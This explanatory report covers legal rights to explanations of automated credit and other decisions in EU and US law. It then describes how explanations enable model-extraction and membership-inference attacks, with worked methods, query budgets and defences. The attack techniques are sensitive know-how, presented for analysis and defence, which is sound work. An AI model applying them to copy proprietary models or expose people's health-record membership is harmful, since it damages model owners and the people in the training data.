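In the leading European case, an Austrian mobile phone operator refused a €10-a-month contract to a customer, called CK in the court papers, because an automated assessment by the credit-rating company Dun & Bradstreet had found her not creditworthy. CK complained to the data protection authority, which ordered Dun & Bradstreet to give her "meaningful information about the logic involved", a phrase from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data-protection law. The company went to court, arguing that because of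 a trade secret it did not have to tell her more than it already had.

CK had received a score and a statement that the company had given certain socio-demographic data equal weight. According to the EU Court of Justice's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), this information suggested that her credit standing was very good, which made the refusal harder to understand. An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that the explanation was inadequate. The city of Vienna, which had to enforce the ruling, decided that the company had done enough, although the company had told CK nothing new. CK sued again, and a Vienna court asked the Court of Justice what the company had to explain to her.

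The mismatch between the explanation and the refusal does not prove manipulation. The Court considered the possibility that Dun & Bradstreet had never shown CK the profile it had prepared for the phone operator.

### How much the company had to disclose

The Vienna court's expert wanted CK to receive her data, the mathematical formula, the value the company had given her for each factor, and the intervals within which different data are assigned the same value. The company would also have had to list scores calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the answer.

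For the toy loan model, this would mean sending every refused applicant the complete scoring formula. An applicant could copy the model exactly from a single letter, and the list of scores could expose other people's data.

The Court of Justice set a different standard, holding that the GDPR gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of such decisions. Lawyers had long disputed this because the word "explanation" appears only in a non-binding part of the regulation. The company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that CK can understand which of her data it used. Neither a complex formula alone nor a description of every step meets this standard, because neither is concise and intelligible. But a company can't use its model's complexity as an excuse for explaining nothing.

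For a credit profile, the Court suggested that telling the applicant to what extent a change in her data would have led to a different result could be enough. This is close to a counterfactual explanation, although the Court did not prescribe how to calculate one. The Court also required Dun & Bradstreet to explain why the result it had sent CK differed from the real profile, if the Vienna court confirmed the difference.

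The duty falls on the company that calculates the score, even though another company refuses the contract. Mondaq's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* traces this to an earlier judgment about the German credit agency SCHUFA, in which the Court held that a score counts as an automated decision if the other company "draws strongly" on it. Without that rule, the operator could have said it didn't know how the score worked, and Dun & Bradstreet could have said it hadn't refused anyone.

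### Who may see a trade secret

A company that believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret or another person's personal data must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the competing interests and decides how much the applicant may see. An Austrian law generally denied access whenever it would compromise a trade secret, and the Court held that EU law does not allow such a blanket exclusion.

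The Court's procedure separates two recipients with different needs. CK needs to understand the refusal and contest it, while an authority may need the formula to check whether the explanation is true. Disclosure to an authority is also safer, because its staff have a duty of professional secrecy and no obvious reason to copy a credit model. But the Court specified a procedure, not its outcome, so applicants may receive more detail in some cases than in others.

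Withholding details from applicants does not always keep a rule secret. Chen and Storchan (2021) warn in *Seven challenges for harmonizing explainability requirements*, a short paper from the bank J.P. Morgan, that recipients of detailed explanations could pool them to reconstruct a model. Their example is the "5/24 rule" of the bank's credit-card business, Chase, which generally refuses a new card to anyone who has opened five or more cards in the past 24 months. Customers worked out the rule by comparing decisions. This shows that customers can collude, but it is weak evidence against explanations, because the decisions were enough to reveal the rule.

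### Article 86 of the AI Act

The GDPR right that CK used covers decisions based solely on automated processing. A lender might avoid it by having an employee make the final decision, at least if the employee doesn't simply follow the score. The EU's AI Act partly fills this gap. Its *Article 86* entitles people to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in a decision and the decision's main elements. The deployer, the organisation that uses the system, must provide these explanations.

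The right applies only if the system is on the Act's list of high-risk uses in Annex III, which includes credit assessment, and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. It does not cover systems for critical infrastructure. Article 86 also applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right, so CK would still have to rely on the GDPR.

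It is less clear how many people can use Article 86 in December 2026. According to *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, from the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, the Act became generally applicable on 2 August 2026. A few days earlier, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* had postponed many of the high-risk rules but left Article 86 unchanged. The rules on classification, technical requirements and operators' obligations now start on 2 December 2027 for systems on the Annex III list, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

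The right to an explanation therefore seems to apply already, before the rules that define a high-risk system take effect. The amending regulation also exempts operators of systems in use before the high-risk rules start, unless the design later changes significantly. Read literally, this exemption covers Article 86 too. Public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case, but a private lender that keeps its present system might never owe an explanation under Article 86. CK's right under the GDPR does not depend on any of these dates.

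BEUC's *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a position paper from the umbrella group of European consumer organisations, argues for a broad reading of the right, under which an explanation should help people detect breaches of the Act, such as biased data or a lack of human oversight. A SHAP chart or counterfactual cannot show whether an employee really reviewed a decision, so on this reading a deployer would have to disclose facts about its organisation as well as its model.

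### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 and Regulation B, which implements it, require a lender that refuses credit to give its specific principal reasons, either with the refusal or on request, whether a person or a computer made the decision. The lender can't just say that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score. Lenders usually give no more than four reasons, often from a standard list. One example is "balances on bankcard or revolving accounts too high compared to credit limits".

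The official interpretation of Regulation B does not require lenders to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. A letter can therefore comply without revealing any weights or thresholds. But the lender must report the factors it actually used, and it may not omit a principal reason.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the agency responsible for Regulation B, withdrew 67 guidance documents in May 2025. This did not remove the duty to state reasons, which comes from the Act and the regulation.

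### What the common formats would disclose

The refused applicant in the toy model could receive any of the following explanations. The legal assessments are tentative because much depends on the letter's wording and any information sent with it.

| Format | What the applicant reads | Enough under the GDPR? | Enough under US law? | What it reveals about the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List of reasons | "Debt too high, savings too low" | Probably not alone | Yes, if these are the principal reasons | Which features counted most against this person |
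| SHAP ranking | "Debt, then savings; income counted in your favour" | Possibly, with an account of how the lender used the data | Yes, if it names specific reasons | The order of the features for this person |
| Counterfactual | "With a third less debt, you would have got the loan" | Possibly, following the Court's suggestion | Not if it leaves out a principal reason | One point on the decision boundary |

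Any of these might help to explain the decision's main elements, but none would satisfy Article 86 on its own, because the deployer must also explain the AI system's role.

Small changes in an explanation's format can greatly increase what it discloses. If the lender adds the SHAP values to the ranking, two letters can be enough to reveal the toy model's weights and averages, as in the earlier example of the stolen report. Three applicants who pool their counterfactuals have three points on the toy model's boundary, which are normally enough to reconstruct the rule. A model with hundreds of features would require hundreds of letters, but an online service that answers repeated queries could supply that many explanations much faster.

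A counterfactual also shows how close the applicant was to approval. *XposedMIA* (Hamdache, Oksuz and colleagues, 2026) uses this distance for membership inference. So an explanation that keeps the lender's formula secret may still disclose something about other people's records.

### Several true reasons for one refusal

*Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* argues that even a truthful explanation cannot settle a dispute if an interested party chooses it. In a cooperative setting, such as debugging, everyone wants the most useful explanation. A loan refusal is adversarial because the applicant may use the explanation to challenge the decision, so the lender has an incentive to give one that is hard to contest.

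The argument depends on the claim that a complicated model has no single true reason for its output. Methods can divide responsibility among the features in several defensible ways, and no neutral standard exists for choosing between them. The paper demonstrates this by applying four methods to the same prediction, made for one person by a model trained on US census data. One version of SHAP gave the first feature a strong influence, while a method based on counterfactuals rated the ninth feature highest. A lender could choose whichever result suited it without stating anything false.

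US law leaves room for this choice, since the official interpretation of Regulation B accepts more than one way of selecting reasons. A lender may report the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average of all applicants, or furthest below the average of those who only just passed. In the toy model, comparing the refused applicant with the average applicant gives the same SHAP values as before (1 for income, −1 for savings and −1.5 for debt), so the letter would cite debt and savings.

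Now suppose the applicants who only just pass have an average of (1.5, 1, 1). Compared with them, the refused applicant loses 1 point for income and nothing for savings or debt, so the letter would cite only income. Both letters are accurate and use a method the official interpretation accepts, but after reading the second, an applicant would have no reason to check whether the lender had recorded their debt wrongly.

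The Court of Justice's standard is less ambiguous in one respect, because it requires the company to explain the procedure it actually applied. For the toy model, the only correct answer is the formula. But the explanation must also be concise and intelligible, so a company whose model has hundreds of features has to simplify and can choose what to leave out.

### Contesting an incomplete reason

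An incomplete explanation can still help the person who receives it. If a letter cites high card balances, the applicant can check whether the balances are right, and the Fair Credit Reporting Act gives people in the US the right to dispute incorrect data in their credit reports. Others can also test a counterfactual. If the lender states that a third less debt would have been enough, then uses the same model to refuse someone with that lower debt and otherwise identical data, it needs to explain the inconsistency.

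CK's case supports this reply. The explanation she received was inadequate, but it contradicted the refusal, and the Vienna court could see this without the formula.

The reply works less well for discrimination. A woman who receives a letter accurately giving her debt as the reason for refusal can't tell whether the lender would have approved a man with the same debt. *Post-Hoc Explanations* suggests testing the model's decisions directly in such cases. Chen and Storchan describe an investigation by New York's financial regulator into complaints that Apple's credit card treated spouses unequally. The regulator attributed the differences to the spouses' credit reports and found no violation of fair-lending law. An individual explanation could have alerted a customer to a problem but not shown whether the lender treated similar couples differently.

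BEUC's proposal would use explanations in this more limited way. A consumer would ask for an explanation, then complain to an authority if it suggested a breach. The lender could still choose a reason that arouses no suspicion, so authorities would also need to investigate without waiting for complaints.

If a lender has too much freedom to choose its explanation, a more drastic solution is to restrict which models it can use. *Post-Hoc Explanations* concludes that a society unwilling to trust the owners of black-box models with that freedom should require models that people can interpret directly. A short scorecard would leave less room for selective explanations, but it would be easier to copy.

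### Explanations for doctors and security analysts

A hospital's AI system assesses patients, but its explanations usually go to clinicians. The GDPR right to an explanation does not normally arise when a doctor makes the diagnosis, although it might if the doctor merely passes on the system's result. Article 86 of the AI Act covers the uses listed in Annex III, and an AI system does not fall under it just because it is part of a medical device. Article 13 is more relevant to these devices. It requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for the organisations using them to interpret the output, and it is among the rules postponed to August 2028.

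*Post-Hoc Explanations* treats medical diagnosis as a partly cooperative setting, since developers and doctors both want a system that helps patients. This is a fair description of everyday use, but less so of buying a system, because the supplier may want its heatmaps to make a poor model look reliable.

Who receives the explanations also affects how much information is exposed. A refused borrower may receive one letter, while a radiologist may see heatmaps for thousands of scans. The radiologist can already access the patients' records, so the heatmaps reveal little new about them, but someone who took over the radiologist's account would have far more material for studying the model than the borrower has.

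In security operations, explanations usually go to an analyst who works for the organisation under attack. A malware detector judges files rather than people, so the subject of its decision has no right to an explanation. Someone who writes malware could use an explanation to learn which features to change to avoid detection, so the defender has good reason to give detailed explanations to analysts but none to outsiders.

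Monitoring software that flags employees is a harder case. An employee who loses their job because of an automated alert may have a right to know why, unless an exception in EU or national law applies. The employer could explain which actions led to the alert without revealing the thresholds, which others could use to avoid being flagged.

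## Prediction services that return explanations, and the copying of their models

A competitor can often get explanations of a company's model by becoming a customer, even though it usually has no legal right to them. Many companies keep their models on their own servers and sell predictions from them. Customers send a record, pay for the request and receive a prediction, and some services add an explanation. With enough replies, a customer can copy a model that may have taken years of data collection and training.

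Suppose a company sells loan scores to small lenders, and a competitor signs up as a lender to copy the model. To sell its own scores, the competitor needs an accurate copy. It needs a copy that matches the original, including its mistakes, if it wants to study the model in private, for instance to find applications that the model wrongly approves. In both cases, explanations help only to the extent that they let the competitor copy the model with fewer requests than it would need with predictions alone.

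### What commercial services return

Hamdache and colleagues report that some prediction services offer explanations, and that services often cap the number of queries and check them for suspicious patterns. It is harder to say which explanations each service returns in December 2026. In most experiments on copying, the researchers trained the target model themselves and simulated the service. Oksuz and colleagues summarise 25 attack studies and describe one as demonstrated on services from Google, Microsoft and IBM. That study used Shapley values to try to recover private data, not to copy a model. So there is some evidence that outsiders have been able to get SHAP-style explanations from large vendors, and less evidence that they can get raw gradients or exact counterfactuals.

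Many cloud platforms also explain models that customers train on them. Customers are entitled to everything these explanations reveal, so the risk starts when they show the explanations to their own users. A small lender that includes a SHAP chart in every refusal letter, for example, is in effect running an explanation service.

### One gradient for a linear model

The toy lender would reveal its three weights, (2, 1, −3), by returning a single gradient. Milli, Schmidt and colleagues (2018) point out in *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations* that the same is true of any linear model, because its gradient is its list of weights.

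A service that returns a probability p from the logistic curve only adds a step:

w = ∇p / (p · (1 − p)).

For the refused applicant, p is about 0.27 and the gradient is about (0.39, 0.20, −0.59). Dividing the gradient by 0.27 × 0.73 gives (2, 1, −3) again. The number of queries saved grows with the number of features. Milli and colleagues needed one gradient query instead of 784 ordinary ones to copy a one-layer classifier of 784-pixel images of handwritten digits.

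### Jumps in the gradient of a small network

A neural network has no single list of weights to read off, but a network built from ReLUs consists of linear pieces. Milli and colleagues analyse networks with one hidden layer,

f(x) = Σ wᵢ · max(Aᵢ·x, 0),

where the sum runs over h hidden units and Aᵢ lists the weights that unit i gives to the input features. Each unit is off on one side of a flat surface and on on the other. Between these surfaces the gradient stays constant, and on crossing the surface of unit i it jumps by wᵢAᵢ, up to a sign.

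The attacker therefore follows a random line through the input space and finds each jump in the gradient by repeatedly halving the interval that contains it. Subtracting the gradients on either side of a jump gives the weights of one unit. In the two-pixel model max(x₁, x₂), for example, the gradient jumps from (0, 1) to (1, 0), and the difference, (1, −1), contains the weights inside the model's only ReLU. Once the attacker has found every unit, they use a further 2h outputs to determine the signs.

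With high probability, this recovers a network that computes exactly the same function, in a number of queries that grows as

O(h log h).

The number of queries needed with gradients does not depend on d, the number of input features. The network has dh + h parameters and each reply contains d + 1 numbers, so any method needs at least about h queries. Without gradients, an attacker needs at least on the order of dh queries. For images of 784 pixels, gradients reduce the number of queries by a factor of several hundred.

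The theorem assumes exact gradients, exact outputs and freedom to submit any numbers as an input. It also assumes that the hidden units have no constant terms and that their weight vectors are linearly independent, so there can't be more hidden units than features. A loan model with three features could have at most three hidden units. Milli and colleagues leave open whether the result extends to networks with another layer.

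### Gradients from larger networks

For other networks, Milli and colleagues trained a copy to match the target's gradients as well as its outputs. The attacker had 10,000 unlabeled images of the kind the target classifies and used a copy with the same architecture as the target. On MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, a copy of a convolutional network (the usual type for images) reached 95% accuracy after 10 gradient queries, compared with 1,000 queries using outputs alone.

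Much of the difference arises because a gradient reply contains many more numbers than an ordinary one. Ten gradients over 784 pixels contain at least 7,840 numbers, while 1,000 replies that give a probability for each of the ten digits contain 10,000. The attacker still makes a hundredth as many requests, which matters when a service charges for requests or limits them.

On CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, copying the same type of network took 100 gradient queries instead of 10,000 ordinary ones. For two deeper networks, VGG11 and ResNet-18, gradients cut the number of queries needed to reach 75% accuracy by only a factor of ten. When the attacker guessed the architecture wrongly and used a ResNet-18 to copy VGG11, gradients helped very little.

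Gradients helped more when the attacker had no suitable images and submitted random noise. On the CIFAR-10 convolutional network, the copy reached 50% accuracy after 10 gradient queries, but only 11% after 10,000 ordinary queries, which is about the accuracy of guessing among ten classes.

*MEGEX* (Miura, Shibahara and Yanai, 2022) studies attackers who have no training data. Such an attacker trains an extra network, the generator, to produce images for training the copy. To improve the generator, the attacker needs to know how the target's output changes with each pixel. Without explanations, the attacker has to estimate this from many additional queries, but a gradient explanation contains it.

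According to Oksuz and colleagues, MEGEX reached 81.13% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with 2.5 million queries, while an existing attack that didn't use gradients needed 20 million for the same result. With 20 million, MEGEX reached 91.61%. The two attacks used closely matched architectures and training settings, so the gradients probably explain most of the reduction in queries. At a tenth of a cent per query, the attack would cost $2,500 instead of $20,000. A company could afford that, but 2.5 million queries is 50 times the number of images in the CIFAR-10 training set, so a service would have plenty of opportunity to notice the attack.

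### Counterfactuals for linear models

A gradient gives the model's slope at the point the competitor queries, while a counterfactual shows where the decision changes. In the toy model, one Euclidean counterfactual was enough to reveal the lender's rule. *Linear Model Extraction via Factual and Counterfactual Queries* (Otto, Kurtz and colleagues, 2026) gives the general conditions under which this happens.

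The counterfactual is the point where a ball growing around the refused applicant first touches the decision boundary. With Euclidean distance the ball is round, so only one flat boundary can touch it at that point, and the attacker can calculate that boundary's tilt. If the distance is the sum of the absolute changes, the ball has corners and normally touches the boundary at one of them. Boundaries with many different tilts could touch the same corner, which is why the advice to cut debt by a third revealed so little about the other weights.

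Otto and colleagues prove that one counterfactual is enough for any distance without such corners. For the others, p + 1 are enough, where p is the number of features. The toy model would therefore need four, although three suitable points on the boundary would also be enough. Robust counterfactuals, which keep a margin from the boundary, each require one additional ordinary query, so the margin at most doubles the number of requests the attacker must make.

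These results depend on a service that always returns the exact nearest counterfactual and accepts any real number for every feature, whereas an actual loan form has categories, whole numbers and limits.

A competitor who has collected some decisions but can't choose the queries can still infer other decisions. If a linear model approves one applicant and refuses another, it must also refuse everyone further along the line from the approved applicant through the refused one. The toy lender approves (0.5, 2, 0.5) and refuses (1, 1, 1), so it must refuse (1.5, 0, 1.5). A counterfactual lets the competitor infer more decisions, because the model also refuses everyone who is closer to the refused applicant than the counterfactual is. Otto and colleagues give formulas for all the decisions that follow from a given set of replies.

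### Training a copy on boundary points

Few commercial models are that simple. Aïvodji, Bolot and Gambs (2020), in *Model extraction from counterfactual explanations*, attacked small neural networks by training a copy on both the submitted records and their counterfactuals. The method needs no theory of how the target model works, and the training data contain equal numbers of each decision because every counterfactual receives the opposite decision from its record.

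The table gives the copy's fidelity on Adult Income, where the target model predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000. The ranges cover attackers who did and didn't know the target's architecture, and explainers that did and didn't use the training data. Neither factor affected fidelity much.

| What the attacker knows about the data | 100 queries | 1,000 queries |
|---|---|---|
| Has records from the same source | 89.0–89.4% | 94.2–94.9% |
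| Knows how common each value of each feature is | 86.2–86.5% | 92.6–93.5% |
| Knows only which values are possible | 81.6–82.3% | 83.7–85.8% |

Aïvodji and colleagues compare these results with an ordinary attack that used 8,059 queries, records from the right source and no counterfactuals, and reached a fidelity of only 81.3%. That comparison makes the counterfactuals look more useful than they are. The ordinary copy was right about people's real incomes 76.06% of the time, and about 76% of the people in the data earn $50,000 or less, so it had probably learned to give nearly everyone the same answer. If so, a copy that gave everyone that answer would also reach a fidelity of about 81%, and the attacker in the bottom row did only slightly better. But an attacker who knows how common each value is, which official statistics may reveal, gets a useful copy.

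Returning several different counterfactuals per request, as many services might do to give applicants a choice, increased fidelity further.

### Asking from both sides

A copy trained on a record and its counterfactual tends to misplace its boundary. In the toy model with income and savings fixed at 1, the lender accepts debts up to about 0.67. The competitor asks about a debt of 1 and receives a counterfactual of 0.65. A classifier trained on these two points will usually separate them near the middle, at about 0.83, and would approve many people whom the lender refuses.

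In *DualCF*, Wang, Qian and Miao (2022) solve this by submitting the counterfactual, 0.65, as a new query. The service returns the nearest input with the opposite decision, say 0.68, and the midpoint of the two, 0.665, is close to the true boundary. For a linear model, they prove that one such pair can determine the whole rule if both counterfactuals are the same distance from the boundary, on opposite sides.

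The proof does not cover other models. In experiments with neural networks on five datasets, including two about credit, copies trained on these pairs agreed best with the target when there were few queries. Their advantage shrank as the number of queries grew, since enough ordinary predictions also show where the boundary lies. Counterfactuals therefore help a competitor most when it can make only a few queries.

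The attack works only if the service explains approvals as well as refusals. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that such services are uncommon. A lender has little reason to tell a successful applicant what would have led to a refusal.

### Exact copies of trees and forests

A decision tree divides the input space into boxes and gives the same answer everywhere inside a box. *From Counterfactuals to Trees* (Khouna, Ferry and Vidal, 2025) describes an attack that uses counterfactuals to find the edges of these boxes. It first queries the model at the centre of the input space. If the centre is at (0.5, 0.5) and the nearest counterfactual is (0.5, 0.4), the model must have a threshold at 0.4 on the second feature. The attack splits the space there and repeats the procedure in both parts. It finishes with a part when it finds no counterfactual there, because the model then gives one answer throughout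 that part.

The resulting tree agrees with the target on every possible input. This also works for random forests, because many trees together still divide the inputs into boxes.

In tests on COMPAS, a forest of 100 trees with about 6,900 nodes took an average of 130 queries to copy. Forests of 25 and 50 trees took slightly more, so adding trees did not make the forest safer. Two attacks that trained a copy on counterfactuals used 3,000 queries each and came close to perfect fidelity, but could not guarantee it.

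The budget is small partly because this version of COMPAS has only five features, three of them yes-or-no. In the worst case, the attack could need 241 queries for a model that has ten thresholds on each of two features and uses them in every combination, and about 322,000 queries with five such features. Khouna and colleagues ran their forest experiments only on COMPAS, and on single trees their attack's advantage over an older method was less clear for large trees with many features.

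The attack also requires the service to return the provably nearest counterfactual within any region the attacker specifies. A lender might offer something similar by letting applicants mark which features they can't change. Exact search would protect refused applicants against manipulated advice, but it would also make the company's model easier to copy.

However, an approximate search does not reliably protect a model. The two attacks that train a copy generally did better with approximate counterfactuals than with exact ones. Khouna and colleagues suggest this is because the approximate ones are more varied and don't all lie next to the boundary.

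### Feature weights as a guide

LIME and SHAP don't point to the boundary directly. For a linear model, their values can still reveal the weights, as the two letters from the toy lender did, but for more complicated models they are mainly useful for choosing the next query. AUTOLYCUS, an attack that Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday published in 2024, uses the explanation of one record to decide which features to change, submits the changed record, and repeats the process with the new explanation. It then trains a copy on all the answers.

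A competitor who learns from LIME that debt has the largest weight, for instance, will vary debt and reach the decision boundary quickly. If only three of a model's 20 features matter, an attacker without explanations wastes most early queries on the other 17.

Oksuz and colleagues report that their copies closely matched several simple models of tabular data. Copying a logistic regression trained on a breast cancer dataset took 100 queries. Copying complicated trees required a larger and more varied set of starting records. The researchers can't say how many queries the explanations saved on the breast cancer data, because the older attack they would compare against has no reported query count for that dataset.

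The attack failed on images. Oksuz and colleagues conclude that weights for individual pixels were not informative enough. A likely reason is that a column in a table means the same thing in every row, while a pixel may show a stroke of the digit in one image and background in the next. Changing one pixel also rarely changes the decision. The gradient attacks avoid this difficulty because they fit the copy to the whole gradient at once instead of picking out pixels to change.

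Other attacks do the same with feature-importance maps, training the copy to reproduce the target's explanations as well as its predictions. Oksuz and colleagues cite a study of one such attack that compares copies trained with and without explanations in the same experimental design. The explanations raised the copy's accuracy by up to 1.25 percentage points on MNIST and up to 9.25 on CIFAR-10. On easy tasks, an attacker can learn most of the target's behavior from its predictions alone.

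### Why the budgets don't compare

The counterfactual attack took 130 queries and the gradient attack took 2.5 million, but they had different targets and different standards of success, so these counts can't be used to calculate how much more dangerous counterfactuals are than gradients.

| Attack | Target | What the service must return | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient matching | Image networks | Gradients and outputs | Accuracy on test images |
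| MEGEX | Image networks | Gradients and probabilities | Accuracy on test images |
| Training on counterfactuals | Small networks for tables | Decisions and approximate counterfactuals | Agreement on test records |
| Tree reconstruction | Trees and forests | The nearest counterfactual in a chosen region | Agreement on every input |
| Linear recovery | Linear models | The exact nearest counterfactual | Agreement on every input |
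| AUTOLYCUS | Simple models for tables | Decisions and LIME or SHAP values | Similarity to the target |

A copy's accuracy can differ considerably from its rate of agreement with the target. If the target and the copy are each right 95% of the time but make mistakes on different inputs, they disagree on 10% of inputs. A competitor who wants to sell predictions wouldn't mind, but one who wants to find the target's mistakes would find the copy's instead.

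How easily a competitor can copy the loan-score company's model depends more on the type of model than on the type of explanation. If the model is linear, as many credit models are, a few replies in almost any numerical format reveal it. A forest is vulnerable mainly when the service returns exact counterfactuals. The competitor would need many queries to copy a large image network, even with gradients.

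### Query limits

A cap of 100,000 requests a month would spread MEGEX's 2.5 million queries over more than two years. It would not delay an attack that needs only 1,000 queries, and a small lender could easily have that many real applicants. Aïvodji and colleagues note that their attack doesn't use one answer to choose the next query, so a competitor can submit all the records in one batch, as an honest lender would. A competitor can also divide the queries among several accounts under different names.

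Monitoring should work better against attacks that choose their queries step by step. The tree attack submits artificial applicants at the centres of boxes, and Wang and colleagues' attack sends the service's own counterfactuals back to it. But blocking queries that match counterfactuals would also block applicants who had followed the service's advice exactly, since their new applications would match too.

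Explaining only refusals is a simpler restriction. It would prevent an attacker from getting explanations on both sides of the decision boundary, and would probably hamper the tree attack, which needs explanations for both decisions. The lender's refused applicants would still receive their explanations.

A company can also train its model to give unusual answers to a few secret inputs, as a watermark. If a competitor sells access to a copy, the company can check the copy for those answers. Aïvodji and colleagues note that this doesn't help against a competitor who only uses the copy internally.

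### Coarser answers and noise

The company could return less detail, such as a ranking of the features or advice that changes only one of them. Rounding a counterfactual also hides some of the boundary's tilt, but it can make the advice wrong. The toy applicant's Euclidean counterfactual is about (1.14, 1.07, 0.79). Rounded to one decimal place, it becomes (1.1, 1.1, 0.8), which scores −0.1, so the lender would refuse an applicant who followed the advice. Rounding every feature in the lender's favour gives (1.2, 1.1, 0.7), which the lender would approve but which requires 40% more change from the applicant.

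Noise has mostly been a poor defence against copying. SmoothGrad made false saliency maps harder to produce, but it did practically nothing to prevent copying, even with the settings that gave Milli and colleagues the best-looking maps. Oksuz and colleagues also found, for another attack on image models, that simple changes to the explanations altered the copy's accuracy by at most 0.65 percentage points. Processing the gradients had more effect on MEGEX. Explanations from SmoothGrad and integrated gradients still helped the attacker on pictures of clothing and house numbers, but they helped less on CIFAR-10.

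A copied model is trained on many replies, so independent errors in them tend to cancel out, while an honest customer has only one reply and gets its full error.

Withdrawing the explanations altogether would not end the attacks either. Oksuz and colleagues cite an attack in which the attacker derived explanations from the predictions and so kept part of the advantage.

### Private counterfactuals and their cost

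Differential privacy is a more formal way to add randomness. It ensures that adding or removing one person's training record hardly changes the probability of any output. Oksuz and colleagues describe an experiment in which ordinary counterfactuals improved the copy, while counterfactuals generated with differential privacy reduced the copy's agreement with the target almost to that of an attack without counterfactuals.

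This is encouraging, but the mathematical guarantee covers the training records, not the model. A competitor could copy the entire decision boundary without learning whether any particular person was in the data. The protection against copying is a side effect of less precise answers, and a different attack might get around it.

The same imprecision also affects people who need the advice. Suppose the toy lender adds a random error with a standard deviation of 0.2 to each feature of the counterfactual. An exact counterfactual lies on the boundary, so about half of the noisy ones would lead to another refusal. For the advice to work 95% of the time, the lender would have to aim for a score of about 1.23 instead of 0. The refused applicant starts at −1, so the recommended changes would more than double. The amount of noise a real service needs depends on the data and the strength of the guarantee,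 but it leaves applicants with either failed advice or larger changes to make.

The lender could instead test each noisy counterfactual and send only those that its model approves. This keeps the advice valid but also gives a competitor a correctly labelled example with every reply. A lender that sells its scores may do better to send exact advice only to applicants whose identity it has checked, and give bulk customers a short list of reasons.

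## Health models and the exposure of training records

Copying a model harms the company that owns it. The replies that make copying possible can also harm people whose records trained the model, by revealing that their records were used. Hamdache and colleagues give the example of a model that classifies types of cancer. If everyone in its training data had cancer, learning that a person's record was used reveals that the person had cancer.

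Membership inference usually starts from a record the attacker already holds. An insurer might have a customer's test results without knowing what a specialist concluded from them. How much the insurer learns from membership depends on who else is in the training data. If half the records came from healthy volunteers, membership shows only that the customer took part.

Membership inference is older than its use on machine learning. In 2008, Homer and colleagues showed that they could detect one person's DNA in pooled genetic data, and the US National Institutes of Health closed public access to such databases. *On the Privacy Risks of Model Explanations* (Shokri, Strobel and Zick, 2019) cites this case and notes that Britain's data-protection regulator lists membership inference as a threat in its draft guidance on auditing AI.

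### Why members look different

Membership inference works mainly because models overfit, meaning they do better on their training records than on new ones. Shokri and colleagues attacked a network that predicted which of 100 procedures a Texas hospital patient had. It was right for 98% of the patients in its training data and 52% of other patients.

An attacker who knows the correct answers can exploit the model's higher accuracy on members without any explanation, by guessing "member" whenever the model is right. On a list with equal numbers of members and non-members, this "gap attack" would correctly classify 98% of the members and 48% of the non-members, or 73% overall. An explanation's marginal leakage is whatever it adds to such a baseline.

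Explanations can reveal whether a record was in the training data through their variance, the record's distance to the decision boundary, and how fast the model's confidence falls when someone perturbs the important features. The first two signals work because training tends to push the decision boundary away from the training records, so new records lie closer to it on average.

Near the boundary, a small change in a feature moves the predicted probability a lot, so the gradient has large entries. Shokri and colleagues measure this with

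Var(φ) = Σ (φᵢ − average of φ)²,

where φᵢ is the explanation's value for feature i, and guess "member" when the result is below a threshold. For the toy lender's approval probability, the refused applicant's gradient of (0.39, 0.20, −0.59) has a variance of 0.54. An applicant with a score of −4, much further from approval, has a gradient of about (0.035, 0.018, −0.053) and a variance of 0.004. The attacker would guess that the second applicant was in the training data.

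The attacker can also get the distance from a counterfactual. The refused applicant is 0.27 from the nearest approved point and the applicant with a score of −4 is 1.07 away, so the attacker again guesses that the second applicant is the member.

The attacker disturbs the features step by step, starting with those the explanation ranks highest, and records the model's confidence after each step. Confidence tends to fall further for members, presumably because the model has memorised some of the disturbed details. Oksuz and colleagues report results for this attack, developed by Liu and colleagues, with seven explanation methods on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs. The area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a random member scores higher than a random non-member, was between 0.915 and 0.931, where guessing gives 0.5. The explanations account for only part of this result,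 because the attack also worked well without them.

### Gradients leaked and LIME did not

Shokri and colleagues ran 100 attacks on each of six datasets. The variance of the gradient revealed training-set membership in the Texas hospital data and in a dataset of shopping histories. It failed on two collections of photographs, where the variance fluctuated too much from image to image. It also failed on US census data and on records of diabetic patients from 130 US hospitals. The diabetes model had barely overfitted, with an accuracy of 64% on its training records and 61% on other records.

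The relationship between gradient size and membership also depended on the number of features. On artificial data with up to about 100 features, the two were almost unrelated. A relationship appeared between 1,000 and 10,000 features, then weakened as the model stopped learning well. The Texas data has 6,170 features and the diabetes data has 127.

Shokri and colleagues detected no additional leakage from the explanation when the attacker already knew the model's exact error on each record. The explanation added more leakage when the attacker otherwise saw only the predicted label.

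Attacks on LIME and SmoothGrad did no better than guessing. Shokri and colleagues suggested that this was because both methods query the model on artificial inputs, where its behavior has little to do with any training record. They considered this a flaw in the explanations, since explanations of a model that has memorized its training data should reflect that memorization.

The LIME result came from a small experiment. Because LIME was slow, the experiment used models trained on 1,000 records and covered only the hospital and shopping data. The gradient attack also failed on the shopping data in this smaller setting, so the failure of the LIME attack there is weak evidence that LIME is safer. The experiment also examined only the variance of LIME's weights. The conclusion still lasted for years, and *Privacy Risks and Preservation Methods in Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, a 2025 review,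 describes perturbation-based explanations as comparatively resilient.

### Reading the distance out of LIME

XposedMIA, which Hamdache and colleagues published in November 2026, uses more of the LIME explanation. LIME's linear model, with weights e and a constant b, has a boundary of its own. The attack calculates the record's distance from it,

d = |e·x + b − 0.5| / ‖e‖,

where x is the record in LIME's scaled units, 0.5 is the probability at which the decision changes, and ‖e‖ is the length of the weight vector.

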